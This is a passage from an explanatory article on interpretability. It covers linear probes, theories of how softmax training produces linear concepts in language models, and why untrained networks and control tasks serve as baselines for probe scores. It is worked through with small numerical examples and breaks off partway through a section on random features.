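# Untrained networks and control tasks as baselines for explaining linear features in language models

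## Background: what a linear probe score can and cannot show

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense. Researchers keep the network frozen while they fit the probe. If the probe predicts the property well on examples it was not fitted on, the property is linearly decodable.

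Probes supply much of the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal numbers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase up to December 2025, 447 of them from that year. One family of theories holds that language models contain such directions because they are trained to predict the next word through an output function called the softmax. A high probe score is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), who work on vision models, call high accuracy too permissive a test because a sufficiently rich network with random weights can also pass it.

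### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors come from an embedding matrix, which has one row for each entry in the vocabulary (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in every sentence.

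The vectors next pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. It may contain a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After some layers, the hidden state for "bank" in a sentence about rivers can differ from the one in a sentence about loans, although both started from the same row of the embedding matrix.

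Neither part of a layer discards the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it to the old vector, and the path that carries the old vector forward is a residual connection. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step for layer k in a form close to this:

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + attention updateₖ + feed-forward updateₖ

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the formula repeatedly to show that, apart from some rescaling, the hidden state at any layer is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that information added in this way persists unless a later layer removes it. This matters for probing because the word's embedding is the first term of the sum, so a hidden state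 halfway up the stack may still carry the word's identity. The addition is part of the network's design and happens whether the weights are trained or random.

After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each vocabulary entry. The model takes the inner product of each of these vectors with the last hidden state: it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. This gives one score for every possible next token. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

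p(i) = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h)

Here h is the last hidden state, after a final normalization, and uᵢ is the unembedding vector of token i. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training adjusts the embedding matrix, the layers and the unembedding together to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Before training, the weight matrices normally hold random numbers. An untrained network has all or some of its weights left at these random values. It still produces hidden states at every layer when given text, so a researcher can fit a probe to them.

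### What a probe computes

A linear probe has the same mathematical form as the last step of the network, with a different target. It takes a hidden state h from the chosen layer and computes

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row of weights for each possible label and b has one number for each label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used this formula when they introduced the name. If the target is a quantity, such as the latitude of a city, the softmax drops out and the probe is an ordinary linear regression. A probe can have many parameters despite its simple form: with 45 labels and hidden states of 1,000 numbers, W contains 45,000 weights.

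To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled text through the frozen network and stores the hidden state for each example. An optimizer then adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Alain and Bengio note that this is a convex problem, so the optimizer cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The score is usually accuracy on held-out examples, the share that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy on the training examples would mean little, since a probe with enough input dimensions can fit even random labels.

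A linear probe measures the form of the information in a layer more than its amount. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, a layer can make a property easier for a linear classifier to detect without adding information.

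A probe score also depends on more than the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as a function of the network, the probe and the data used to train each.

Whatever baseline it is compared with, a probe score also cannot show that the rest of the network uses a property to produce the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish that claim from the claim that the property is linearly decodable from a hidden state, which is all that probing can show. As Barez and colleagues observe, a hidden state may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Evidence of use requires an intervention, such as altering the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a closely related example of a mismatch between measurement and claim, in which researchers find that a concept is decodable and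 report that the network computes it.

### Four possible sources of a score

Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word with its grammatical category, is a convenient example. In the sentence "Soon she was running the office", from Zhang and Bowman (2018), *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, the labels are adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, -ing verb, determiner and noun. The standard scheme for English newspaper text has 45 such labels. Suppose a linear probe on a middle layer labels 97% of held-out words correctly. This figure is realistic, since Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, obtained 97.2% from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention.

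Explaining such a number requires distinguishing word types from word tokens. A word type is a distinct word, and a word token is one occurrence of it in text. "The cat saw the dog" has five word tokens but four word types, because "the" occurs twice.

Some of the 97% may come from the words themselves. Many English words take the same label nearly every time they occur. For example, "the" is almost always a determiner. A list of words with their most common labels could therefore tag much of a newspaper correctly without a network. A probe can use the same regularity whenever the hidden state still identifies the word.

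The architecture may also contribute to a probe's score. Attention combines each word's vector with the vectors of other words, even when the weights are random. For example, "running" is a verb after "was" but probably a noun after "the". A random mixture of the two word vectors will generally differ between those cases, and a probe can use that difference even though the network is untrained.

A probe's score can also come from what the probe itself learns. The newspaper collection that Hewitt and Liang used has almost 40,000 labelled training sentences, enough for a probe to build its own table of words and labels. They argue that if a representation loses none of the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The score then reflects the probe's capacity and the size of its training set. The probe's learning is distinct from the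 contribution of the words, since a probe with enough capacity could memorize labels unrelated to grammar.

Finally, training may have arranged the hidden states by part of speech. Nouns and verbs tend to precede different words, so distinguishing them helps a network predict the next token. Of the four sources, only this one would support the softmax explanation, and the 97% figure does not show how much it contributes.

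### Which baseline isolates which source

A baseline is a second score, from a comparison in which one or more of the sources are missing.

The simplest baseline is guessing. With 45 labels, a uniform random guess is right about 2% of the time, while always guessing the most common label is right as often as that label occurs. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) gave every class in their tests of sentence properties the same number of examples, so that uneven label frequencies would not inflate the scores. Some researchers also refit the probe after shuffling the training labels, as *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) does in a study of emotion in language models. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score near chance, and a score well above chance suggests a fault in the procedure. A score above chance on the real labels shows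 that there is something to explain, but little more.

An input-only baseline predicts labels from the text alone, without using the network. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes one for probes that predict whether a prompt is unsafe. The experimenters fit the same kind of classifier to word counts instead of hidden states, giving less weight to words that most prompts share. They also try pairs of adjacent words, short sequences of characters and prompt length, and use the best text classifier as the baseline. For tagging, Zhang and Bowman use a look-up table that gives each word its most frequent label in the training set. A probe on pre-trained word vectors, another common comparison, is not strictly input-only, because the vectors are themselves learned.

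An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, but its weights are drawn at random. The researcher passes the same text through it and fits a new probe to the resulting hidden states. The words, the architecture and the probe's own learning can all still contribute to the score. Researchers must also choose how much of the network to randomize. Conneau and colleagues, for instance, placed random layers on top of pre-trained word vectors.

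A control task keeps the same network but changes the labels. Each word type gets a random but fixed label, so a probe can do well only by memorizing each word type's label.

| Baseline | What the researcher changes | What can still produce a score | What the distance from the real score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or majority guess | Removes the input | Label frequencies | Words, architecture, probe and training together |
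| Input-only | Replaces hidden states with the words or their counts | Words and the learning of the probe | Architecture and training |
| Untrained network | Replaces trained weights with random ones | Words, architecture and the learning of the probe | Training |
| Control task | Replaces real labels with a random one per word type | Word identity and memorization by the probe | How much easier the real labels are than arbitrary ones |

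A good result on one baseline does not justify leaving out another, because they measure different things. A control task uses the same network, so it cannot separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. A comparison with an untrained network does separate them, but it does not show how much of either score came from memorization. These sources can also overlap. A probe that can already tag a word from its identity gains nothing when the architecture supplies the same answer through context. The last column therefore gives an interpretation of each difference, not an exact division of the 97%.

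### From comparing layers to explaining training

Probing was first used to study representations, not to test theories about training. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies that fitted classifiers to static word embeddings, which give each word type a single vector, to evaluate those embeddings in finer detail. Alain and Bengio then placed probes throughout image classification networks, mainly to study how linear separability changes with depth. The absolute score matters less for that purpose because the labels are the same at every layer. It becomes important when someone uses it as evidence of what a network has learned.

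Researchers have probed networks with random weights almost since probing began. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network at both the beginning and the end of training. By 2018, Conneau and colleagues and Zhang and Bowman were including untrained networks in their comparisons, and Zhang and Bowman did so specifically to study the effect of training. They also connected the method to reservoir computing, an older technique in which engineers leave a recurrent network random and train only a classifier that reads its output. People had already used such systems for speech recognition and time-series prediction, so there was good reason to expect usable information in a random network. Barez and colleagues still recommend comparing a probe with one trained on random representations, alongside a control task.

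Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy shows how much of a probe score exists before any next-token training. Suppose an untrained copy of the tagging network scored 94% with an identically fitted probe. That would leave three of the 97 points for training to explain, and the softmax might not be responsible for even those. The softmax explanation relies on the fact that, under a softmax, the log of the ratio between two next-token probabilities is a linear function of the last hidden state. But training also exposes the network to the statistics of a large body of text and changes every layer below the last, so a network trained with another output function might have gained the same three points.

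## Stating the claim under test: how softmax training is said to produce linear concepts

The softmax explanation starts from a short piece of algebra. Take two tokens, such as "king" and "queen", and divide the probability of one by the probability of the other. Both softmax formulas have the same denominator, so it cancels. Taking the logarithm of what remains gives

log [p(king) / p(queen)] = (u(king) − u(queen)) · h

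where h is again the last hidden state and u(king) is the unembedding vector of "king". The left side, called the log-odds of the two tokens, is therefore linear in h, and its weights are the difference between the two unembedding vectors.

This holds for any weights, trained or random. A linear regression could perfectly recover an untrained network's log-odds for "king" over "queen" from its last hidden state, even though those log-odds would be unrelated to gender. For the identity to explain a linear concept such as gender, the same direction must work for every pair of words that differ in gender.

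Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers and the vocabulary has four words. The table gives two possible sets of unembedding vectors.

| Word | Organized vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 1) | (0.3, −0.8) |
| queen | (2, −1) | (−0.5, 0.4) |
| man | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.7) |
| woman | (0, −1) | (0.2, −0.5) |

In the organized set, king minus queen and man minus woman are both (0, 2). If the last hidden state is (1.5, 0.2), the four words get probabilities of about 0.57, 0.38, 0.03 and 0.02, and the log-odds of the male word over the female word are 0.4 in both pairs. Adding 1 to the hidden state's second coordinate raises both log-odds by 2, so that coordinate works as a gender direction.

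In the random set, the differences are (0.8, −1.2) and (0.7, 1.2). Both log-odds are still exactly linear in the hidden state, but the two pairs have no gender direction in common, because adding 1 to its second number lowers the log-odds of "king" over "queen" by 1.2 and raises those of "man" over "woman" by 1.2.

### Concepts as shared directions

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) turned this requirement into a definition in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They describe a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The concept has a linear representation in the unembedding if every pair's difference vector is a positive multiple of one vector v, so that all the differences point the same way. The log-odds of each pair then equal v · h times a positive number that depends on the pair, so v also serves as a linear probe on the last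 hidden state for the concept's value in the next word.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb tense, country and capital, and English and French. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the held-out difference pointed along it. For comparison, they did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs aligned much better than the random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats". A French–Spanish direction computed only from word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages at the last hidden state.

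These results describe one trained model and do not explain how training produced the directions. They also cover a narrow class of concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method needs binary concepts with single-token pairs, which a concept like truthfulness does not have.

The softmax also does not fully determine the geometry. Park and colleagues show that one can multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix, and every last hidden state by the inverse of its transpose, without changing any probability. Exactly parallel vectors stay parallel under this operation, but a cosine of 0.6 between two vectors could become 0.1 or 0.9. Since all these versions have the same training loss, the loss alone cannot explain why training produces high cosines, and an explanation has to consider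 how the optimizer updates the parameters.

### A model of contexts and concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers such an explanation. It assumes that a fixed set of binary concepts underlies all text. Each token corresponds to one complete setting of the concepts. For example, "king" could be (royal = 1, female = 0). A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, which gives (royal = 1, female = ?). The next token's probabilities depend on the context only through the concepts it fixes.

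The network in this account consists of two lookup tables, with no attention or layers. One table holds an unembedding vector for each token. The other holds a context vector for each pattern of fixed and open concepts, which takes the place of the last hidden state. A softmax over the inner products of the context and unembedding vectors gives the token probabilities. With seven concepts, there are 128 tokens and 2,187 context patterns.

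Jiang and colleagues call a concept linearly encoded in the unembedding if all its difference vectors are positive multiples of one unit vector, which is essentially the definition above. They define linear encoding on the context side the same way, using pairs of patterns such as (royal = 1, female = 1) and (royal = 1, female = 0). They give two separate reasons why training should lead to linear encoding.

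### Matched log-odds make differences parallel

Theorem 3 of the paper assumes that, across all contexts that leave a concept open, the model gives the same log-odds for every pair of words that differ in the concept. For instance, if 60% of people in the imagined text were male, the log-odds of "king" over "queen" and of "man" over "woman" would both be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

The proof uses the softmax identity, by which each of these log-odds is the inner product of a difference vector with a context vector. If all of them equal 0.4, then king minus queen and man minus woman have the same inner product with every context vector that leaves gender open. The two difference vectors can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all those context vectors, so their projections onto the subspace spanned by those context vectors are equal.

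In the organized example, the contexts "royal, gender open", "not royal, gender open" and "everything open" could have the vectors (1.5, 0.2), (−1.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.2). Each has an inner product of 0.4 with (0, 2). The three vectors span the plane, so the projection removes nothing.

Jiang and colleagues justify the assumption for statistically independent concepts but acknowledge that it is stringent for real language. Even for independent concepts, a context about commoners rules out both "king" and "queen", so the data cannot determine the ratio between them. If a concept depends directly on n others, a more general version of the theorem only confines the projected difference vectors to a subspace of up to 2ⁿ dimensions. With three such neighbors, the vectors can span up to eight dimensions instead of one direction. The theorem also identifies no direction for a perfectly balanced concept,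 because its log-odds are zero and the projected differences are therefore zero vectors.

### Gradient descent aligns the differences

Theorem 4 covers contexts that determine the concept, such as one where the next word must be male, and does not require matched log-odds. In that context, the correct probability of "queen" is zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing the log-odds of "king" over "queen".

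Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem. Let w(m) be the context vector that fixes "male", w(f) the one that fixes "female", and Δ the difference vector of one word pair, male minus female. The loss for that pair is

exp(−Δ · w(m)) + exp(Δ · w(f))

Gradient descent changes Δ and keeps the two context vectors fixed, so the problem is the same as fitting a linear classifier with weights Δ to two examples. An earlier theorem in optimization shows that gradient descent on such a loss turns the weights toward the direction that separates the examples with the widest margin, whatever their starting values. Every word pair has the same two examples, so all the difference vectors turn toward the same direction and the cosine between any two approaches 1.

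The random vectors from the first table illustrate this. Let w(m) be (1, 0) and w(f) be (0, −1). The loss for each pair becomes exp(−Δ₁) + exp(−Δ₂), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two numbers in Δ. With very small gradient steps, a number that starts at s reaches log(eˢ + t) after training time t.

| Training time | king − queen | man − woman | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, −1.20) | (0.70, 1.20) | −0.44 |
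| 1 | (1.17, 0.26) | (1.10, 1.46) | 0.76 |
| 10 | (2.50, 2.33) | (2.49, 2.59) | 0.998 |

Both differences end up close to the diagonal, and the influence of their random starting points fades.

The context vectors in this example were arbitrary and fixed. As stated, Theorem 4 requires only that they differ, but its proof also needs them to point in different directions. Otherwise, no Δ could have a positive inner product with one and a negative inner product with the other. Random vectors in many dimensions practically never point in the same direction. Under Theorem 4, parallel unembedding differences can therefore arise with random context vectors, even if the layers below learn nothing. A network with frozen random middle layers might show the same effect.

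The lookup table avoids a difficulty by giving the same vector to every sentence that fixes the same concepts. In a real network, "My uncle was crowned" and "The boy grew up to be a" have different last hidden states, and the layers have to bring out what the two sentences have in common. The theorem assumes that this step has already been done.

### The evidence on the context side

Probes read hidden states, so the context side matters more for probing than the unembedding does. Theorem 5 of Jiang and colleagues covers training both tables together on the same two-context problem. If all the vectors start orthogonal and equally long, training aligns the unembedding differences with each other and with w(m) − w(f). Random high-dimensional vectors roughly meet this starting condition. But two contexts give only one difference on the context side, so the theorem does not show that gender differences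 are parallel across contexts, for example between royal contexts and others.

The paper uses simulations for this. The experimenters drew random dependencies among three to seven concepts, hid some of the concept values and trained the two tables to predict the complete setting. The average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was 0.97 to 1.00 in the unembedding and 0.97 to 0.99 on the context side. The vectors aligned even though the concepts were not independent, so matched log-odds cannot be the only cause. Replacing gradient descent with Adam, a more common optimizer, gave similar results.

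The context side did worse when some combinations of concepts never occurred. That case is closer to real language, where most combinations have no word. With ten concepts, the average cosine was 0.95 in the unembedding and 0.78 on the context side; with twelve, it was 0.90 and 0.55. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger simulations may have needed more training, or that the missing combinations added zero probabilities that made the vectors less aligned.

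They also tested whether hidden states and unembedding vectors align in LLaMA-2. One test used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence ending in "heavy". They compared the difference between the hidden states with the difference between the unembedding vectors. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones. Another test used translated sentences, and the French–Spanish difference between hidden states aligned better with the language concepts in the unembedding than with unrelated concepts.

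Jiang and colleagues regard this partial alignment as strong support for the theory and attribute the low cosines to the complexity of natural language. The differences go in the predicted direction, but a cosine of 0.042 corresponds to an angle of almost 88 degrees, whereas under the theorem the angle shrinks to zero. They also compared pairs within a trained model, so the comparison does not show how much alignment an untrained LLaMA-2 would have.

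Both groups also report that unrelated concepts have nearly orthogonal directions. This is weaker evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds similar orthogonality for categorical and hierarchical concepts almost everywhere, including where it should not appear.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that "linear representation structure is not specific to the choice of model architecture" and comes instead from learning the conditional probabilities. This conclusion follows from the design of their model, which has no architecture beyond the lookup tables and the softmax, and they did not compare architectures. If learning the probabilities creates the structure, an untrained network with the same architecture should lack it, which can be tested.

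### Three claims that need separate tests

People who cite these theorems are often thinking of hidden layers. Lee and colleagues object that both groups' guarantees apply only to the last layer, because both define the model as a softmax over inner products with the last hidden state. At a middle layer, the log-odds are still a function of the hidden state, but that function includes all the remaining layers and is generally not linear.

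*Linear structure at the output* means that the unembedding differences for a concept are parallel. Theorems 3 and 4 address this claim directly.

*Linear structure in middle layers* means that the difference vectors between middle-layer hidden states are parallel when the inputs differ in one concept only.

*Linear decodability in middle layers* is what most probing studies measure.

Structure and decodability can each occur without the other. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, with "man" at 0, "woman" at 1, "king" at 5 and "queen" at 6. Both gender differences equal +1, so they are parallel, but no threshold separates the female words from the male words.

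In an example of the opposite case, "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (1, 5), "king" at (0, 5) and "queen" at (1, 0). The first number identifies gender perfectly, but the differences from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are (1, 5) and (1, −5), which have a cosine of −0.92.

| Claim | Prediction for an untrained network | Further premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear structure at the output | Cosines near zero, because random unembedding vectors have no shared direction | None beyond the assumptions of the theorems |
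| Linear structure in middle layers | None from the theorems | The last hidden states have parallel differences too, and the later layers transform these differences in the same reversible way in every context |
| Linear decodability in middle layers | None from the theorems | Training makes the concept easy to separate from other variation, and random layers would not do so |

Parallel differences between hidden states at the last layer do not guarantee parallel differences in middle layers. They would if the later layers multiplied every hidden state by one fixed, invertible matrix, since undoing the multiplication keeps differences parallel. Real layers, however, are nonlinear. They behave roughly like a matrix for small changes to a hidden state, but the matrix varies with the context, so a late layer could make differences parallel that were not parallel before it.

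Applying the theorems to decodability requires another step, because they concern the next word, while a typical probe predicts a property of text the network has already read, such as the part of speech of the current word. The theory applies to such a property only as far as it affects which word comes next.

A high probe score on an untrained network would therefore contradict the added premise that random layers leave the concept hard to decode, but not the theorems of Jiang and colleagues. An untrained network can most directly test the prediction about its unembedding vectors, which a middle-layer probe doesn't use.

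### Theories that reach the hidden layers

Two theories from 2026 are meant to cover what the output-layer theorems leave out. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study networks that learn about objects with two binary properties, shape and color. They score linearity by the cosine between the circle-to-square difference vector for red objects and the one for blue objects. They prove that a score of 1 is equivalent to the definition of linear structure used by Park and Jiang.

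For a network with L hidden layers and no nonlinearities, they derive the score at layer ℓ:

arctanh α(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/L) · arctanh α(input) + (ℓ/L) · arctanh α(L)

Here α(input) is the score of the raw inputs and α(L) is the score of the last hidden layer. Arctanh stretches the interval from −1 to 1 over the whole number line, and the arctanh of the score changes by the same amount at each layer from the inputs to the last hidden layer. At the end of training, the last hidden layer's score lies between the scores of the inputs and the training targets. With six layers, an input score of 0.2 and a target score of 0.9, the score would be 0.63 at layer three and 0.86 at layer six.

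The formula is a precise version of the missing premise because it links the middle layers to the last one. It assumes that all layers amplify a given property equally. If the random layers of an untrained network amplify shape and its interaction with color by the same factor, every layer has the input score, which is 0.2 in the example. In that case, the right baseline for middle-layer structure is the alignment already present in the input, which may not be zero. For example, sentence pairs that all swap "he" for "she" have the same difference vector at that word before the first layer.

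However, the theory creates a problem for the softmax explanation. Yang and colleagues train their networks with squared error and no softmax, yet concept differences can still become parallel in the hidden layers.

Learning may create the structure in many architectures, but their results also show that its strength depends on how the network is built. They proved that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, two common types of nonlinearity never strengthen the alignment and generally weaken it. They then tested a related prediction on Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, using 18 concepts that pair words in two languages. Removing the nonlinearity from the last feed-forward block raised the alignment of all 18.

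Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, does keep the softmax. Wang proves that, in a model that predicts accurately, frequent tokens have nearby unembedding vectors if they occur in similar contexts and distant ones if they do not. To bring in depth, Wang considers a network that applies the same block of layers again and again. Under certain conditions, each pass moves the hidden state closer to the one that the softmax needs. The error after L passes is at most

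κᴸ · (initial error) + δ / (1 − κ)

where κ is a number below 1 and δ measures how imperfectly one block can carry out the ideal step. With κ = 0.5, six passes reduce the first term to 1/64 of the initial error.

Under this account, middle layers hold rough versions of the final hidden state, so they could share some of its linear structure. Wang also bounds the error of a linear probe on the learned representation, if linear scores can approximate the evidence for each class. Of these results, this bound is the closest to a theory of probe accuracy, but it applies to repeated blocks, and most language models have different weights in every layer. It also gives only a maximum error for a suitable network, with no minimum error for a random one.

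Measurements across layers do not fit either account neatly. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked two models questions such as "What is the tense of the previous sentence?" They fitted a linear probe to reproduce each model's answer probabilities from the hidden state for the sentence alone. The property they tested is formally defined for the last layer, and they extended it to the other layers by substituting those layers' hidden states. Surface features became linear in early layers, while more abstract features were most linear in the middle layers.

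Lee and colleagues find the same pattern in many studies of probing and steering. In one 28-layer model, for example, probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 for properties such as truthfulness and refusal. Yang and colleagues' formula has no peak between the input and the last layer, and Wang's bound only shrinks with depth. These theories describe parallel differences and closeness to the final hidden state, so a peak in probe accuracy does not refute them, but they do not explain it either. Lee and colleagues list the peak as an open problem.

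## Why a network with random weights can be decoded linearly

A linear probe often does well on an untrained network, although the softmax theorems do not predict how well it will do. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports that probes are not substantially more accurate on pretrained networks than on randomly initialized ones. This is largely because random weights preserve information about the input. A hidden state still identifies its word, and an average of random word vectors still reflects which words a text contains. Random nonlinear layers also produce many different functions of the input, which a probe can combine into the one the task requires.

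### Hidden states still identify the word

Before training, each word type's row in the embedding matrix is an independent draw of random numbers. The cosine between two such vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d for vectors of d numbers, so the vectors of different word types are nearly orthogonal when d is large. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, d is 768 and the standard deviation is about 0.036.

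A probe can use these directions to store labels. Suppose that 100 words each have a label y of +1 or −1 and an embedding e of length 1. A simple choice of probe weights is the sum of the embeddings, each multiplied by its label. The score for word j is then

w · eⱼ = yⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ yᵢ (eᵢ · eⱼ)

The first term is the correct label. The second is interference from the other words, with a standard deviation of about √(100/768), or 0.36. The score has the wrong sign only if the interference exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens for about 3 words in 1,000.

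An optimized probe can store more labels than this. The limit comes from a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives in a short note. Take p points in N dimensions and assume that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2ᵖ ways to divide the points between two labels. The number of these labelings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

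C(p, N) = 2 · [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

The proof adds one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the old points can pass exactly through the new one, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so that labeling of the old points extends to two separable labelings. Every other separable labeling extends to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, N−1) labelings extend to two. This gives C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula. For three points in a plane, the formula gives 6 separable labelings out of 8.

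With 768 dimensions, the results are as follows:

| Word vectors | Share of two-way labelings that are linearly separable |
|---|---|
| up to 768 | all |
| 1,450 | about 99% |
| 1,536 | half |
| 1,600 | about 5.5% |

Up to 768 points, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ᵖ. At 1,536 points, it includes exactly half of them. The values for 1,450 and 1,600 come from Orhan's approximation for large p. Adding an intercept effectively gives the probe one more dimension, which makes almost no difference here.

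Cover's count applies to the points a probe is fitted on, but a probe for word labels can also work on new text. At the embedding layer, all occurrences of "the" share one vector, so a probe that labels "the" correctly in its training sentences will also label it correctly in held-out ones.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of types, too many for a probe of this size to store an arbitrary label for each. But accuracy is measured over word tokens, and a fairly small number of frequent words make up much of any text. With real labels such as parts of speech, the probe can also predict the most common label for rare words. Storing labels does not help with words absent from the probe's training data, because their random vectors contain no information about their labels.

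Above the embedding layer, the residual connections preserve the word's vector as one term in the hidden state. Its size relative to the random updates depends on the scale of the initial weights. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, calculate what happens without this path. If each layer only averaged the vectors up to the current position, the expected cosine between the tokens of a text after L layers would be about

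1 − (1/L²)(1 − 1/T)

where T is the length of the text. After three layers, the average cosine in a text of 512 tokens would already be 0.89, and it would be hard to tell the words apart.

Word identity can also be decoded from trained networks. When each word type had an arbitrary label, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe labeled 71% of words correctly on ELMo. Voita and Titov's larger, nonlinear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on ELMo's lowest layer and 89.4% on its highest.

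### Averages of random vectors preserve word counts

Many probes predict a property of a whole sentence, such as its sentiment, from one vector. The simplest way to get that vector is to average the word embeddings. If word w occurs c(w) times in a sentence of n words, the average is

m = (1/n) Σ c(w) · e(w)

This is a random projection of the word counts: it multiplies a long list of counts, with one entry for each vocabulary word, by a matrix of random numbers and produces a much shorter list. A probe with weights v then computes

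v · m = (1/n) Σ c(w) · [v · e(w)]

The quantity in square brackets is a fixed score for each word, so the probe adds up word scores exactly as a bag-of-words classifier does.

For example, take four words with random vectors of three numbers each, and a probe with weights (5, −3, −1).

| Word | Random vector | Score from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| great | (2, 1, −1) | 8 |
| dull | (−1, 1, 0) | −8 |
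| film | (1, 1, 2) | 0 |
| plot | (0, −1, 1) | 2 |

The average vector for "great film great plot" is (1.25, 0.5, 0.25), and the probe scores it 4.5. It scores "dull film dull plot" −3.5. The probe classifies both correctly, although the vectors contain no information about what the words mean. All the information about sentiment is in the probe's weights, which come from the labelled examples.

"Plot" gets a score of 2 that it does not deserve. With only three numbers per vector, a probe can choose the scores of three words freely, and the fourth follows from them. More dimensions reduce this problem. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Lopez-Paz and Duvenaud (2013) present in *Random Projections*, makes this precise. If x₁ and x₂ are two long vectors and y₁ and y₂ their random projections, then with enough dimensions

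(1 − ε)‖x₁ − x₂‖² ≤ ‖y₁ − y₂‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x₁ − x₂‖²

for a small ε. Their illustration goes from 40,500 dimensions to 1,000. Texts with different word counts thus remain about as far apart after the projection as before it.

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested this directly on movie reviews labelled positive or negative. They gave each word a random vector, combined the vectors of each sentence and fitted a linear classifier. It reached 62.4% accuracy with 300 dimensions and 72.1% with 4,096, against 50% for guessing. Pretrained word vectors with 300 dimensions gave 77.3%.

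Untrained transformers do something similar in their attention layers. Attention weights come from a softmax over inner products between queries and keys. When the network's weights are small and random, these products are close to zero, so the softmax gives nearly equal weight to every position. Li and colleagues checked this by replacing attention with a plain average, and the similarities between tokens changed in almost the same way from layer to layer. In a model that reads from left to right, the first attention update at each position is therefore close to a random projection of the counts of the words so far.

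Word counts can reveal even grammatical properties of a sentence. One of the tasks that Conneau and colleagues devised is to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb. They kept the target verbs in the test set out of the training set so that a classifier could not memorize them. A classifier that used only word frequencies still scored 77.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could infer the tense from other verbs because most sentences use one tense throughout. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence.

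### Wide random layers act as random features

Adding up word scores cannot capture every combination of words. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. Let a be 1 if the phrase contains "not" and b be 1 if it contains "bad" instead of "good". The phrase is negative if exactly one of a and b is 1, so no weighted sum of them can separate the positive phrases from the negative ones.

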